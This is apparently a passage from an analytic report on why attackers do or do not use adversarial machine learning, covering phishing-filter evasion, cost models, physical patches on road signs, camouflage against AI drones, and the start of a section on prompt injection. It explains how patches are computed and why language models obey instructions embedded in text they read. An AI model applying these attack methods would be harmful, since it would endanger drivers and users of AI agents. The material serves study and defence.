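Blurring or stretching an image defeats software that reads the text in it, and phishers used both techniques long before anyone wrote about adversarial examples in deep learning. Six phishing pages had neither a logo nor a company name. Attackers can do all of this without computing gradients, using little more than an image editor.

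The study is good evidence that crude evasion is common and sometimes works, but weaker evidence that nobody computes adversarial examples. Apruzzese and colleagues admit they cannot be certain, because they cannot tell from a picture how somebody made it. A patterned background behind a logo might be a guess or the output of an optimisation program. They think it sensible to conclude that attackers would choose simple methods that work over expensive ones. That conclusion already assumes that cost decides what attackers do, so the 100 pages are not independent proof of it.

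The way the pages reached the researchers is a bigger problem. A fully successful adversarial example would get a confident score of "harmless" and no analyst would see it, so the queue holds attacks that only partly worked. The sample is also small. Even if criminals made all 100 pages by hand, computed pages could still be up to about 3% of the evasive pages in the queue, at the 95% confidence level.

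### Fooling the classifier is only part of the job

Facebook's spam defences show that fooling a classifier may gain an attacker little. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's owner, Meta, describe four layers. The automation layer checks for scripts and bots. The access layer checks whether an account legitimately obtained its permission to post, since most abuse comes from fake or hijacked accounts. The activity layer checks for behaviour unlike an ordinary user's, such as posting very fast. Only the application layer examines content, and this is the layer that contains the kind of deep learning model researchers usually attack.

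As an invented example, suppose each of the four layers stops 80% of the spam that reaches it. Then 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, gets through. A spammer with a perfect adversarial image would always pass the application layer, which raises the figure to 0.2³, or 0.8%. That fivefold increase is valuable, but reliably passing any other layer would bring the same gain, and a supply of stolen accounts may be cheaper than the research needed to make such an image.

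The layers also make the image harder to compute. Attackers who cannot inspect a model usually send it many variants and observe its responses. Facebook's automation layer blocks rapid querying, and a blocked spammer does not learn which layer was responsible. Facebook may also respond to the same post in different ways, such as banning the user, removing the post, demanding a CAPTCHA or waiting. A patient spammer who behaves like an ordinary user has a better chance. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that some will get past the activity layer this way, because a single spam post earns so little that few spammers would find the wait worthwhile.

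### What an evasion costs

Researchers often measure the effort of attacking a closed model by the number of queries it takes. A 2021 contest showed that this measure leaves out a lot. Contestants had to rewrite the code of ten phishing pages, without changing how the pages looked, so that seven detectors each gave every page a phishing probability below 0.1. Four teams succeeded on every page against every detector, and the organisers ranked them by the number of queries they used.

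| Place | Queries | First and last submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (two people) | 320 | Days 31 and 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Days 31 and 41 |
| 3rd (one person) | 608 | Days 5 and 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Days 17 and 42 |

The winners' attack used the fewest queries, but it took two people 42 days, or seven times as many person-days as the third-place attack, which took one person 12 days. Neither query counts nor elapsed days measure labour. The winners spent some of their time deliberately waiting to see what the others would do, and nobody recorded the hours they worked. They had planned to copy the detectors by querying them heavily, but turned to their knowledge of web code when they saw how few queries the leader had used. The fourth team probably automated most of its attack and may have done the least work.

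An attacker can use expertise to reduce the number of queries needed, or use more queries to make up for limited expertise. Which is cheaper depends on the target. A service like Facebook makes queries expensive, but a criminal who can run the detector on their own computer can make them for almost nothing.

Expertise had an even clearer advantage in a 2020 malware contest. The winning defenders' detector combined known malware signatures, machine learning and a check for repeated probing, and it stopped 77% of the malicious programs contestants sent against it. The winning attackers still got all 50 of their programs past it and every other detector, mainly by embedding each one inside another program file.

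In a 2022 Twitter exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that an attacker's main expense is not computing adversarial examples but building a tool that produces varied attacks with no common mark for a vendor to recognise. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if somebody used them at scale, and that the attacker would then have to rewrite the tool. Battista Biggio, a prominent researcher in the field, replied that he had never meant to beat a complete antivirus product, only to show that some ways of building a detector were much less secure than others. The two positions are largely compatible. Berlin's bet is a vendor's opinion of its own product, and nobody tested it. But he was right to ask how long an attack would keep working, because the attacker has to recover its cost before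 it is blocked.

### The attacker's choice

These considerations fit into one inequality. For an attack *k*, let *s* be the chance that it succeeds, *V* what success is worth to the attacker, and *C* the cost of preparing the attack, carrying it out and turning the result into money. Let *q* be the chance of arrest and *F* the harm that arrest would do to the attacker. The attack's expected net gain is

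*U*(*k*) = *sV* − *C* − *qF*.

An attacker who wants money uses attack *k* only if *U*(*k*) is positive and larger than the net gain from every alternative. A laboratory demonstration shows that *s* is above zero under some conditions, but it usually does not measure *V*, *C* or the alternatives.

An example with invented numbers shows how a working attack can go unused. A criminal puts up 1,000 phishing pages in each campaign and earns $50 from every page that gets past the filter. With blurred logos, 30% get past, and preparation costs $2,000. With computed images, 60% get past, but preparation costs $20,000 because the filter's maker soon learns to recognise the images and the criminal has to rebuild the tool for each campaign. Either way, the criminal faces a 1% chance of a $50,000 penalty.

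| Invented example | Blurred logos | Computed images | Computed images from a $4,000 kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages past the filter | 300 | 600 | 600 |
| Expected gain | $15,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Cost | $2,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Expected punishment | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Net gain | $12,500 | $9,500 | $25,500 |

The criminal makes $3,000 more profit by blurring logos, even though the computed images work twice as well and are also profitable. If someone then sells a $4,000 kit that does the same job, computing the images becomes by far the better choice.

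Even a more expensive kit would cause the switch, because attackers change methods as soon as computed images cost less than $17,000, only 15% below the original price. If the cost had started at $100,000 and fallen steadily, a count of attacks would have shown no computed images until the cost fell below $17,000, and then a sudden change. The lack of concrete evidence that real attackers use gradients is therefore consistent with either a switch that is many years away or one that needs only a slightly cheaper tool.

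Defenders can also cause the switch. If the filter's maker gets so much better at catching blurred logos that fewer than 24% get past, blurring earns less than $9,500. Computed images are then the better choice, even though nobody has improved them or made them cheaper. A forecaster should therefore watch how well crude methods work as well as progress on sophisticated ones.

### Attacks that work but do not pay

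Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, used a similar calculation to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year although many neglect basic precautions. Their attacker goes after *N* people at once and expects to gain

*U*(*k*) = (1 − *P*) × Σ *sᵢ*(*k*) *Gᵢ* − *C*(*N*, *k*).

Here *P* is the chance that a bank or other provider stops the fraud, *sᵢ*(*k*) is the chance that person *i* falls for attack *k*, and *Gᵢ* is what the attacker gains from that person. Florêncio and Herley include no term for punishment because they treat the risk of arrest as negligible. The gain is a sum over everyone attacked, since the attacker cannot tell beforehand who is worth attacking, so one careless person with a full bank account does not make an attack profitable if finding that person means trying a million others.

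Their best example is the dog's name as a password. Suppose that 1% of people use their dog's name as their bank password, and that a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. If the three are independent, an attacker gets into one account per million people. The method is so simple that other criminals will try it and get into the same accounts. If 100 criminals share the proceeds, an account with $100 in it brings each of them an average of $1 for a million attempts.

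Florêncio and Herley also describe attacks that criminals have no need to use because a cheaper alternative exists. In 2010 researchers showed how to make a shop's payment terminal accept a chip card without the right PIN. Florêncio and Herley thought criminals didn't need this attack, since European shops also accepted American cards, which lacked that protection. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, nonetheless describe the criminals who attack chip cards as proactive and quick to update their methods. The two accounts are compatible because Florêncio and Herley allow costs to differ between attackers, which is how they explain why several attacks on the same kind of account coexist. So when most criminals have a cheaper alternative, the more expensive attack is likely to be rare but may still occur.

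An attacker's choice of attack depends largely on how the cost grows with the number of victims. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* gives the example of phishing emails, where sending ten million costs hardly more than sending five million once the equipment is in place. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calls such attacks scalable and those that take work for each victim, such as researching a person's life to write a convincing message, non-scalable. According to Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an attacker who works victim by victim has to find people worth much more than average. That is possible only if wealth is both visible and concentrated among a few people.

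Those people are hard to find. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to break even. Herley shows that the attacker must then look for a visible feature that is about 500 times (1/20 divided by 1/10,000) as common among profitable victims as among the rest. For comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it, and doctors had decades of data to help them improve the test.

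An attack on an AI system can fall on either side of this line. A tool that beats a widely used mail filter is expensive to build, but it works on every customer's mail, so the cost per victim can be tiny. An attack on a building's face-recognition gate needs new work for every building. Other things being equal, criminals are likely to adopt the attack on the filter first.

The criminal still has to turn access into money. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves depend on "mules", who receive the stolen money and send it on in an irreversible form. Herley cites an estimate that the network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners $2.7 million. These figures are old. He mentioned ransomware in only one sentence, as a strategy that works best on people without good backups, and ransomware gangs have since made a business of attacking companies.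 His reasoning still holds, but the growth of ransomware shows that *V* can jump as abruptly as *C* can fall, because a new way of getting paid can make an old attack worthwhile.

### Why criminals keep their old tricks

The theory so far compares attacks at one moment. Allodi and colleagues add time. They call their attacker "work-averse": someone who does not build a new exploit while the old one still brings in enough. If *N* machines are exposed in total and the attacker's present exploits work on a fraction *θ* of them, the number still vulnerable after time *t* is

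*N*(*t*) = *Nθe*^(−*λt*),

where *λ* is the rate at which owners install patches. Adding an exploit means paying a large fixed cost at the start. What it brings in depends on how many *additional* machines it opens, so a second way into machines that are already open is worth almost nothing.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a vulnerable machine earns the attacker $1 a year, and that a new exploit would work on 100,000 machines and cost $75,000 to build. While the old exploit still works on 60,000 of those machines, the new one adds at most $40,000 a year. Once patching has reduced the 60,000 to 25,000, the new exploit can add as much as $75,000 a year and pay for itself in about a year. It might have been possible all along, but the attacker had no reason to build it until then.

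The model predicts that attackers who work at scale will mostly use one vulnerability for each version of a program, prefer vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. Allodi and colleagues tested this by comparing successive attacks on the same machine, using two million attack signatures that the security company Symantec had recorded on its customers' machines. If the model is right, the second attack should usually exploit the same flaw as the first, and hardly ever a different flaw in the same version. They report that the data support all three predictions. An earlier study of more than a million machines, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), found that an exploit lasted about two years before another replaced it, and that the arrival of new exploits depended on how often the software changed rather than on how long people had known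 about the flaw.

This is better evidence than the phishing pages, because the model could have failed the test. It helps explain why phishers still blur logos. If a trick gets enough pages through, they have little reason to develop another. It also suggests that the lag between laboratory demonstration (stage 1) and routine use (stage 5) depends heavily on how long existing methods keep working.

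Attackers may no longer be so slow, though. The sample of records that Allodi and colleagues print involves flaws from 2003 to 2009. By Rapid7's count, most exploitation now begins within a week of disclosure, which is faster than one would expect from people who avoid work. But attackers still exploit only about 1% of all CVEs, so they remain as selective as the model predicts. A fall in the fixed cost of building an exploit would produce this combination. Google suspects that attackers are using AI to turn patches into exploits, which would lower that cost.

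### When a stronger detector pays for itself

Whether a defender should use robust training depends on which attacks the attackers choose. The phishing pages suggest a refinement to the break-even rule of Raff and colleagues, *z* = *Ap*. Robust training protects against small, computed changes, but may do nothing about a page with no logo. So *p*, the share of inputs that are attacks, should count only the attacks that the robust model would stop.

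Suppose that 1% of the pages a filter sees are evasive, and that 3% of those are computed, the most that a sample of 100 handmade pages would leave room for. Then *p* is 0.03%. For a filter that is 95% accurate, robust training is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.03 percentage points of accuracy. If a missed attack does *r* times as much harm as an ordinary error, the limit becomes

*z* = *Arp* / (1 − *p* + *rp*).

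When *r* is 100, a loss of up to 2.8 points is acceptable for the filter. A company therefore cannot settle the question by counting attacks if it does not know how much its errors cost.

The robust model must also save enough to cover its extra training cost, *D*. If each error costs *c*, the model saves money over *n* decisions only when *nc*(*Ap* − *z*) is greater than *D*. With *A* at 95%, *p* at 1% and *z* at half a percentage point, a company that loses $1 per error and spends $1 million on additional training needs about 222 million decisions to recover its money. A large email provider would reach that number quickly, but a firm that screens a few thousand invoices a year never would.

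Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models. They sort attacks by type and by how much the attacker has to know, and they think robust training makes sense for attacks that are realistic and have no simpler remedy. They expect a public-facing fraud detector to attract more attacks than a model used only internally. Their advice is sound for a given *p*, but *p* can change abruptly when attackers switch methods, as in the kit example. A company that follows the advice should at least keep checking whether it still holds.

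### Other motives and falling costs

Nearly all of this theory concerns attackers who want money. Florêncio and Herley exclude state-backed intruders and people seeking revenge or fame, Herley sets aside attacks without a financial motive, and Allodi and colleagues model only attackers who work at scale. These limits are reasonable for explaining ordinary crime, but they leave out some of the people most likely to attempt difficult attacks.

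A stalker or an intelligence service often wants one particular victim. Florêncio and Herley point out that such an attacker picks the method with the best ratio of success to cost against that victim, so even a slight weakness matters. A government might pay $20,000 to get a single malicious file past the scanner at a foreign ministry. It would still prefer a simple method if one worked, since even governments have budgets, as Apruzzese and colleagues note. But it may care more than any criminal about going unnoticed, which favours subtle, computed changes. If such attacks happen, they would reach stage 4, success with harm, long before stage 5, if they reached stage 5 at all. They are also the attacks least likely to appear in a public database.

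For attackers who do want money, the greatest uncertainty is how fast costs will fall. Criminals who work at scale usually buy or rent their tools from a shared market rather than build them, as Allodi and colleagues describe, so one developer's decision can change what hundreds of criminals do. In the invented example, a developer who spent $200,000 on the kit would recover the money from 50 buyers at $4,000 each, and every buyer would earn $13,000 more per campaign than by blurring logos. But widespread use has drawbacks because, as Herley observes, attacks on millions of people are easy to notice and attract both competitors and defenders.

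Published research can also lower attackers' costs. Ransbotham and Mitra studied attacks on 960 firms through 333 software vulnerabilities in 2006 and 2007. Attacks spread about 12 days sooner when somebody disclosed a vulnerability publicly at once instead of telling the vendor first. They also spread faster when a signature for detecting the attack was public, apparently because attackers could learn from it. About half of the 88 machine learning security papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed came with source code. But most of that code attacks models on standard test data, so a criminal would still have to do the engineering that Berlin considered the expensive part.

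AI systems that write software can now do much of that engineering. They make crude attacks cheaper too, but an equal percentage cut saves more money on the expensive attack. If AI halves both costs in the invented example, blurred logos earn $13,500 and computed images earn $19,500, so the criminal switches to computed images. Defenders can also use AI. If the filter's maker uses it to recognise new images twice as fast, and the criminal has to rebuild the tool twice per campaign, the cost returns to $20,000 and blurring is again more profitable. The criminal's choice therefore depends on whether AI speeds up building attack tools more than it speeds up blocking them, which forecasters cannot infer from the general progress of AI.

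Detectors built on language models change the attacker's calculation in a different way. Against an image classifier, a sophisticated attack takes more effort than a crude one. But a language model may follow an instruction in the material it is meant to assess, as the people who hid text for AI advertisement reviewers evidently hoped. Writing such an instruction requires no gradient, copy of the model or specialist, and takes even less effort than blurring a logo, so where it works, the attacker has no easier alternative.

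## Adversarial patches and altered road signs

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern or sticker that makes a vision model misread a scene. Making one usually takes far more work than hiding an instruction in an advertisement, because the pattern has to work when printed and seen by a moving camera in changing light. Researchers have been fooling production cars with altered signs since 2019. Nobody has publicly confirmed that a criminal has harmed a road vehicle this way. The closest thing to real-world use is in the war in Ukraine, where soldiers disguise vehicles by hand.

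### How to compute a patch

When engineers train a model, they adjust its parameters to reduce its error on a set of examples. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to increase the error, as Carlini explained in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. With a patch, the attacker can change only the pixels of a printable region, and looks for the pattern

*p̂* = arg maxₚ E[*L*(*f*(*A*(*p*, *x*, *t*)), *y*)].

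Here *p* is the set of pixel colours in the patch, *x* is a photograph of a scene, and *t* is a random combination of angle, distance and lighting. *A* pastes the patch into the photograph under those conditions, *f* is the model's answer for the resulting picture, *y* is the correct answer, and *L* measures how wrong the model is. E is the average over many photographs and conditions, and "arg max" means the patch with the highest average.

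A program starts with a patch of random colours and pastes it into a batch of photographs. It then shifts every pixel in the patch slightly in the direction that raises the model's average error, and repeats this thousands of times. The attacker then prints the result. To make the model output a particular label, the attacker instead maximises the probability that the model gives to that label.

An attacker needs a model to calculate the patch, but carmakers do not publish theirs. The attacker therefore uses a public model and hopes that the patch also fools the car. Researchers call this a transfer attack. The averaging is also a problem, because a patch that works perfectly at 25 metres and fails at 10 can still have a high average, but a car approaching a sign sees it from both distances.

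### From altered pixels to cars on the road

In 2013, *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier give a wrong answer. According to Carlini, in *Adversarial attacks that matter*, this line of work was entirely about how networks generalise, while a parallel line considered security. The changes existed only in digital files. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, printed a colourful sticker that made a classifier label a banana as a toaster when placed beside it, so the attacker no longer had to control the whole image.

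In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. Their classifier labeled it a 45 mph speed-limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames they filmed from a moving car. But the classifier only had to identify a sign in a cropped image, whereas a car must first find the sign in the scene. The group attacked models that do both in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), with a success rate of 63.5%. *Rogue Signs* (2018) altered advertisements and logos so that a recognition system classified them as traffic signs.

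Researchers then tested attacks on production cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving conditions, and described this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial system of its kind. That year, Tencent's Keen Security Lab made a Tesla Model S steer towards the oncoming lane by putting three small stickers on the road. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee used a strip of black tape to lengthen the middle stroke of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. A 2016 Tesla with a Mobileye camera system read the sign as 85 mph and began to accelerate, though the tape did not fool a newer Mobileye camera. Also in 2020, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues reported in *Phantom of the ADAS* that they had made a Tesla stop by showing a stop sign for a fraction of a second in a billboard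 advertisement.

All of these are stage 2 demonstrations. They also show that cruder methods often work, since neither a strip of tape nor a picture of a stop sign requires computing a gradient. They could not establish how many other cars would have made the same mistake.

### Thirty attacks on four cars

In the broadest test of this kind, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide traffic signs from the recognition systems of four borrowed or rented cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They presented the paper, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They keep the models anonymous, but all four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed-limit signs, and one both.

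Wang and colleagues chose three published attacks that had already transferred from one academic model to another: the detector attack by Eykholt and colleagues, *Seeing isn't Believing* by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2019), and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* by Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022). None had public code, so the team had to rebuild them in consultation with the original researchers, which gives some idea of the work a criminal would face. The rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals on the same models, or better.

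The team computed each attack on two public models, then printed the results and mounted them in a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign and drove past at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car's screen failed to display the sign when the driver needed to react to it, which does not show that the attack would cause a crash.

The team tested 30 combinations of five car-and-sign pairings, three attacks and two models, trying each combination three times. Two combinations, both on stop signs and against the same car, succeeded every time, and the other 28 always failed. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other models.

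| Attack | Published transfer rate | Success on the four cars | Average success with a known model | Estimate with sign memory, known model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 10% | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 10% | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0% | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The attack with the best published record did not work on any of the cars. But the 6.67% success rate assumes an attacker who chooses a pattern and a car without testing them first. Someone who rented the vulnerable model and tried all the patterns beforehand would find one that worked in all three runs. One of the four cars was vulnerable in this way, although the sample is far too small to show how common such cars are. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts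 every car sold by five brands, which is a lot to infer from a test of four vehicles.

### Why one good look is enough

Wang and colleagues suspected that cars keep detected signs in memory. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, then hid it for up to a minute. When they drove three of the four cars past the spot, the system behaved as if the sign were still there. These cars kept the detection until they had passed the sign's location, however long that took, whereas ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most.

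With such a memory, a patch that hides a sign has to work during the whole approach, because the car needs only one good look. A patch that creates a false sign has to work only once. Suppose that the approach offers *m* separate chances to memorise a sign, and that the patch fools the model at each with the same probability *x*, independently of the others. Then

chance of hiding the sign = *xᵐ*, and chance of creating a false one = 1 − (1 − *x*)*ᵐ*.

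If *x* is 80% and *m* is 3, the two chances are 51% and 99%. If *x* is 50% and *m* is 5, they are 3% and 97%.

The study's full measure for hiding attacks allows the success rate to vary with distance:

∏ *fᵢ*^(*d*/*nvt*).

The distance *d* from which the car can read the sign is split into *n* stretches, and *fᵢ* is the patch's success rate in stretch *i*. The car travels at speed *v* and needs time *t* to memorise a sign. The symbol ∏ means that the terms for all the stretches are multiplied together, so a low success rate in one stretch sharply lowers the result. The attack by Eykholt and colleagues hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. Its average success rate is 56.8%, but its estimated success rate against a car with memory is 6.6%.

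However, memory cannot fully explain the failures. The one car without it resisted all six attacks the team tried on it, and the car that missed the stop signs had it. The 6.6% estimate also depends on an assumption about *t*. The experiments showed that one second is long enough to memorise a sign, and the estimate averages over values of *t* from 0.05 seconds to 1 second. If cars need the full second, the formula gives roughly 15% for the same attack at 30 mph.

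The low speed of the tests may have made hiding harder too. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph and under 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the cars on the roof had about six times as long to detect the sign. The team also tested only hiding attacks on the cars. They estimate that the attacks by Zhao and colleagues have success rates on unfamiliar models of 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for creating a false one. The results from the four cars are therefore weak evidence about false signs, although anyone who wants a car to see a false stop sign can put up an ordinary one.

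### Glasses, make-up and traffic cones

Researchers have also fooled vision models with patterns that people wear. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) describes computed patterns, printed on glasses frames, that made a face-recognition model identify one male wearer as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of images. *Adversarial T-shirt!* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a computed shirt pattern that hid its wearer from a person detector with a 57% success rate in physical tests. Both teams knew the model they were attacking.

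Protesters have mostly improvised. In 2010 the artist Adam Harvey designed CV Dazzle, a style of make-up and hair that broke up the facial features a common face detector then relied on. From 2019 a London group called the Dazzle Club painted their faces in a similar style for walks against face-recognition cameras. This was at most an attempt (stage 3). There is no good evidence that it defeated the cameras, and neural networks have largely replaced the detector Harvey designed the style to defeat. The fraudsters who beat the Chinese tax office's face check did not use a computed pattern either.

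In 2023 Safe Street Rebel, a group opposed to driverless taxis in San Francisco, used an even simpler method to stop Waymo and Cruise cars, placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Unlike the face paint, this plainly worked, and the cars stayed where they were. The group disrupted an AI system for its own ends, but it used no deceptive pattern, so a forecast about adversarial patches should not count the incident.

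### Tyres on bombers and stripes on trucks

Armies have a stronger motive than protesters to fool vision models. In August 2023 satellite images showed Russian bombers at the Engels-2 air base with tyres laid across their wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare sensor images with stored pictures of targets. It cites Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as saying that many vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. The War Zone treats this as confirmation of Russia's purpose, but Moore's remark is about the effect on the models.

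It is unclear whether the tyres protected any aircraft. Defense Express, a Ukrainian military outlet quoted by RBC-Ukraine, reported that Ukraine hit Tu-22M3 bombers at the Olenya base even though every Tu-22M3 there had tyres on it. This shows that the tyres can fail, but judging whether they help at all would require knowing how many weapons missed and how each was guided. Russia also repainted warships of its Black Sea Fleet at about the time Ukraine began using Storm Shadow missiles. The War Zone thought the dark, infrared-suppressing areas were very likely meant to break up the ships' outlines, but there is no public information on whether the paint worked.

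The latest case is more clearly about AI. In late May 2026 Russian military bloggers began posting photographs of army trucks painted with white zebra stripes or leaf-like swirls. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) cites a blogger who said the paint was meant to counter the Hornet, a US-made drone that uses AI to help it aim in the last phase of flight. Nothing suggests that anyone computed the patterns. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, calls them "extemporized" and compares them with the dazzle paint the Royal Navy introduced in 1917 to confuse submarine crews.

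Todd Humphreys, of the University of Texas, explains in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* that dazzle paint can work because it makes a truck unlike the images in the classifier's training data. A computed patch instead exploits how a model responds to particular changes in its input. Dazzle paint requires no knowledge of the drone's software, but the painter can't tell in advance whether it will work.

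There are several reasons to doubt that it does. Thermal cameras detect the heat of an engine whatever the colour of the truck. Stripes also make the truck more conspicuous to people, and Brave1, Ukraine's defence innovation platform, has said that a human always authorises a strike, as Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) reports. The paint could therefore help only if it stopped the software from drawing the operator's attention to the truck. One of the Russian bloggers expected no effect on modern algorithms. A Ukrainian drone commander told Army TV that his unit would hit the trucks however Russia painted them, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*, but a commander could be expected to say this whether or not the paint worked.

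Any benefit is also likely to be brief. Humphreys thinks that Ukraine would need thousands of images of painted vehicles to retrain a classifier, after which Russia could change the paint. Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* cites AI experts who expect any vivid pattern to work only briefly. Moore warned that retraining gains very little if it takes six months and the enemy changes its disguise the next day. Newdick points out that Ukraine could instead train drones to hunt for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. But the researcher Branka Marijan told France 24, in an article that Modern Ghana republished, that such a drone might flag a civilian vehicle with a similar logo.

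The tyres and the paint both belong at stage 3, because armies have tried them against weapons in real use but nobody has confirmed that they saved anything. The six years between the printed patch of 2017 and the tyres of 2023 are not a reliable measure of the lag from research to use, because there is no evidence that the Russian crews took the idea from research, and camouflage is much older than neural networks.

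### Why there are so few cases

From 2017 to early December 2026, there were no publicly confirmed cases of a criminal harming a road vehicle or its occupants with an adversarial patch or altered sign aimed at the vehicle's vision model. Unreported cases could exist, since no one has searched every crash file for evidence of these attacks.

The threat from adversarial patches and altered road signs has stayed small even though defences against adversarial attacks remain weak. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini described breaking a defence from a leading security conference by changing one character of code, which cut the model's accuracy under attack to 5%. The best defences for a standard set of small images had hardly improved in four years, and more than 9,000 papers had produced very limited progress on a task that any five-year-old can do. In earlier slides,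 Carlini asked "Do we have real attacks yet?" and urged colleagues to study real systems with realistic threat models. His examples were content filters, malware scanners and ad blockers, which people have everyday reasons to evade.

Few people have a reason to put an adversarial patch on a road sign. Someone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it down, which also works on human drivers. A patch that fools only the car is useful mainly to someone who wants to attack driverless vehicles or make a crash look like the car's fault. Crashes also bring little profit, so *V* in the attacker's inequality is small, and the punishment for killing someone is severe. Even a fraudster who stages collisions for insurance money can simply brake hard. Most attackers would therefore not use patches even if they worked perfectly.

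The attacks' unreliability probably matters less than the 6.67% suggests. An attacker could rent a car and test patterns until one worked, as one did on the vulnerable car in the NDSS study. But the attacker cannot choose which car models pass the sign, so the method is better suited to attacking one known vehicle than to indiscriminate sabotage.

Poor detection may hide failed attempts, since a driver who notices a missing speed limit on the dashboard is unlikely to report it. It is less likely to hide serious harm, because a sticker stays on the sign after a crash and several crashes at one junction would attract investigators. A projected image is the exception because it leaves nothing behind.

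### What could change

War changes most of these conditions. Paint is cheap, a truck and its crew are valuable, and the army has no simpler way to get rid of a drone's camera. An army that recovers a crashed drone may also be able to extract its model and compute a pattern against it. That would help considerably. When Wang and colleagues tested the hiding attack by Zhao and colleagues, its average success rate was 87.1% when they knew the model and 38.9% when they did not. The first computed pattern to cause confirmed harm may well appear on a battlefield, and a forecasting question about crime would not cover it.

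Wider deployment alone is a weaker argument. At least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023 already offered camera-based sign recognition, and no known crime followed. The more important change is that some vehicles no longer have a driver to notice the mistake. A false sign that would only annoy a human driver could help an attacker stop or divert a driverless vehicle, although the cones show that a crude method may be enough.

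Some experimental vehicles and drones also use vision-language models, which process images and text together and can treat the words on a sign as an instruction. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) optimised the wording and appearance of such signs and reported success rates of up to 81.8% against a driving model and 68.1% against a drone looking for a place to land. These were research systems, so the result belongs at stage 1. But writing a command takes much less expertise than computing a pattern, and a person could try it with a marker pen and cardboard.

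## Prompt injection

A vehicle that obeys a command on a cardboard sign has been attacked by prompt injection, because its model should have treated the sign as part of the scene. Most prompt injections arrive as text in a web page, an email, a bug report or a bank transfer. The attack got its name in September 2022, and the clearest case of its use to steal money came in May 2026. By December 2026 criminals were selling tools for it, though most of the injections that security firms had found had no known victim.

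### Why a model obeys text it should only read

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When someone asks an assistant to summarise an email, the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the email all go into that sequence. Special tokens mark where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give some parts more authority than others. Training doesn't guarantee this behaviour, so the model may still treat a sentence in the email as an instruction.

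A programmer can reliably prevent SQL injection in any one program by sending the database the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model receives instructions and outside text through the same channel, so developers can't separate them this way. They can add a filter that looks for suspicious wording, or a second model that judges each action, but both make mistakes.

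Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied how models decide which part of the sequence a piece of text belongs to. Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, describes their result on his blog. The models relied more on the style of the text than on the markers around it, so they gave text written like their own private reasoning some of the authority of that reasoning. When the researchers rewrote their attacks in a different style but kept the meaning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. A vendor can therefore train a model to resist the wordings it knows about and still not know how many other wordings would work.

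### What an injection needs in order to do harm

Prompt injection can cause harm only if the model follows instructions in untrusted text, has access to something valuable, and can act or send data out. Willison argues that an assistant can leak data when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send data out, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent that can make payments or delete files can cause harm without sending anything out.

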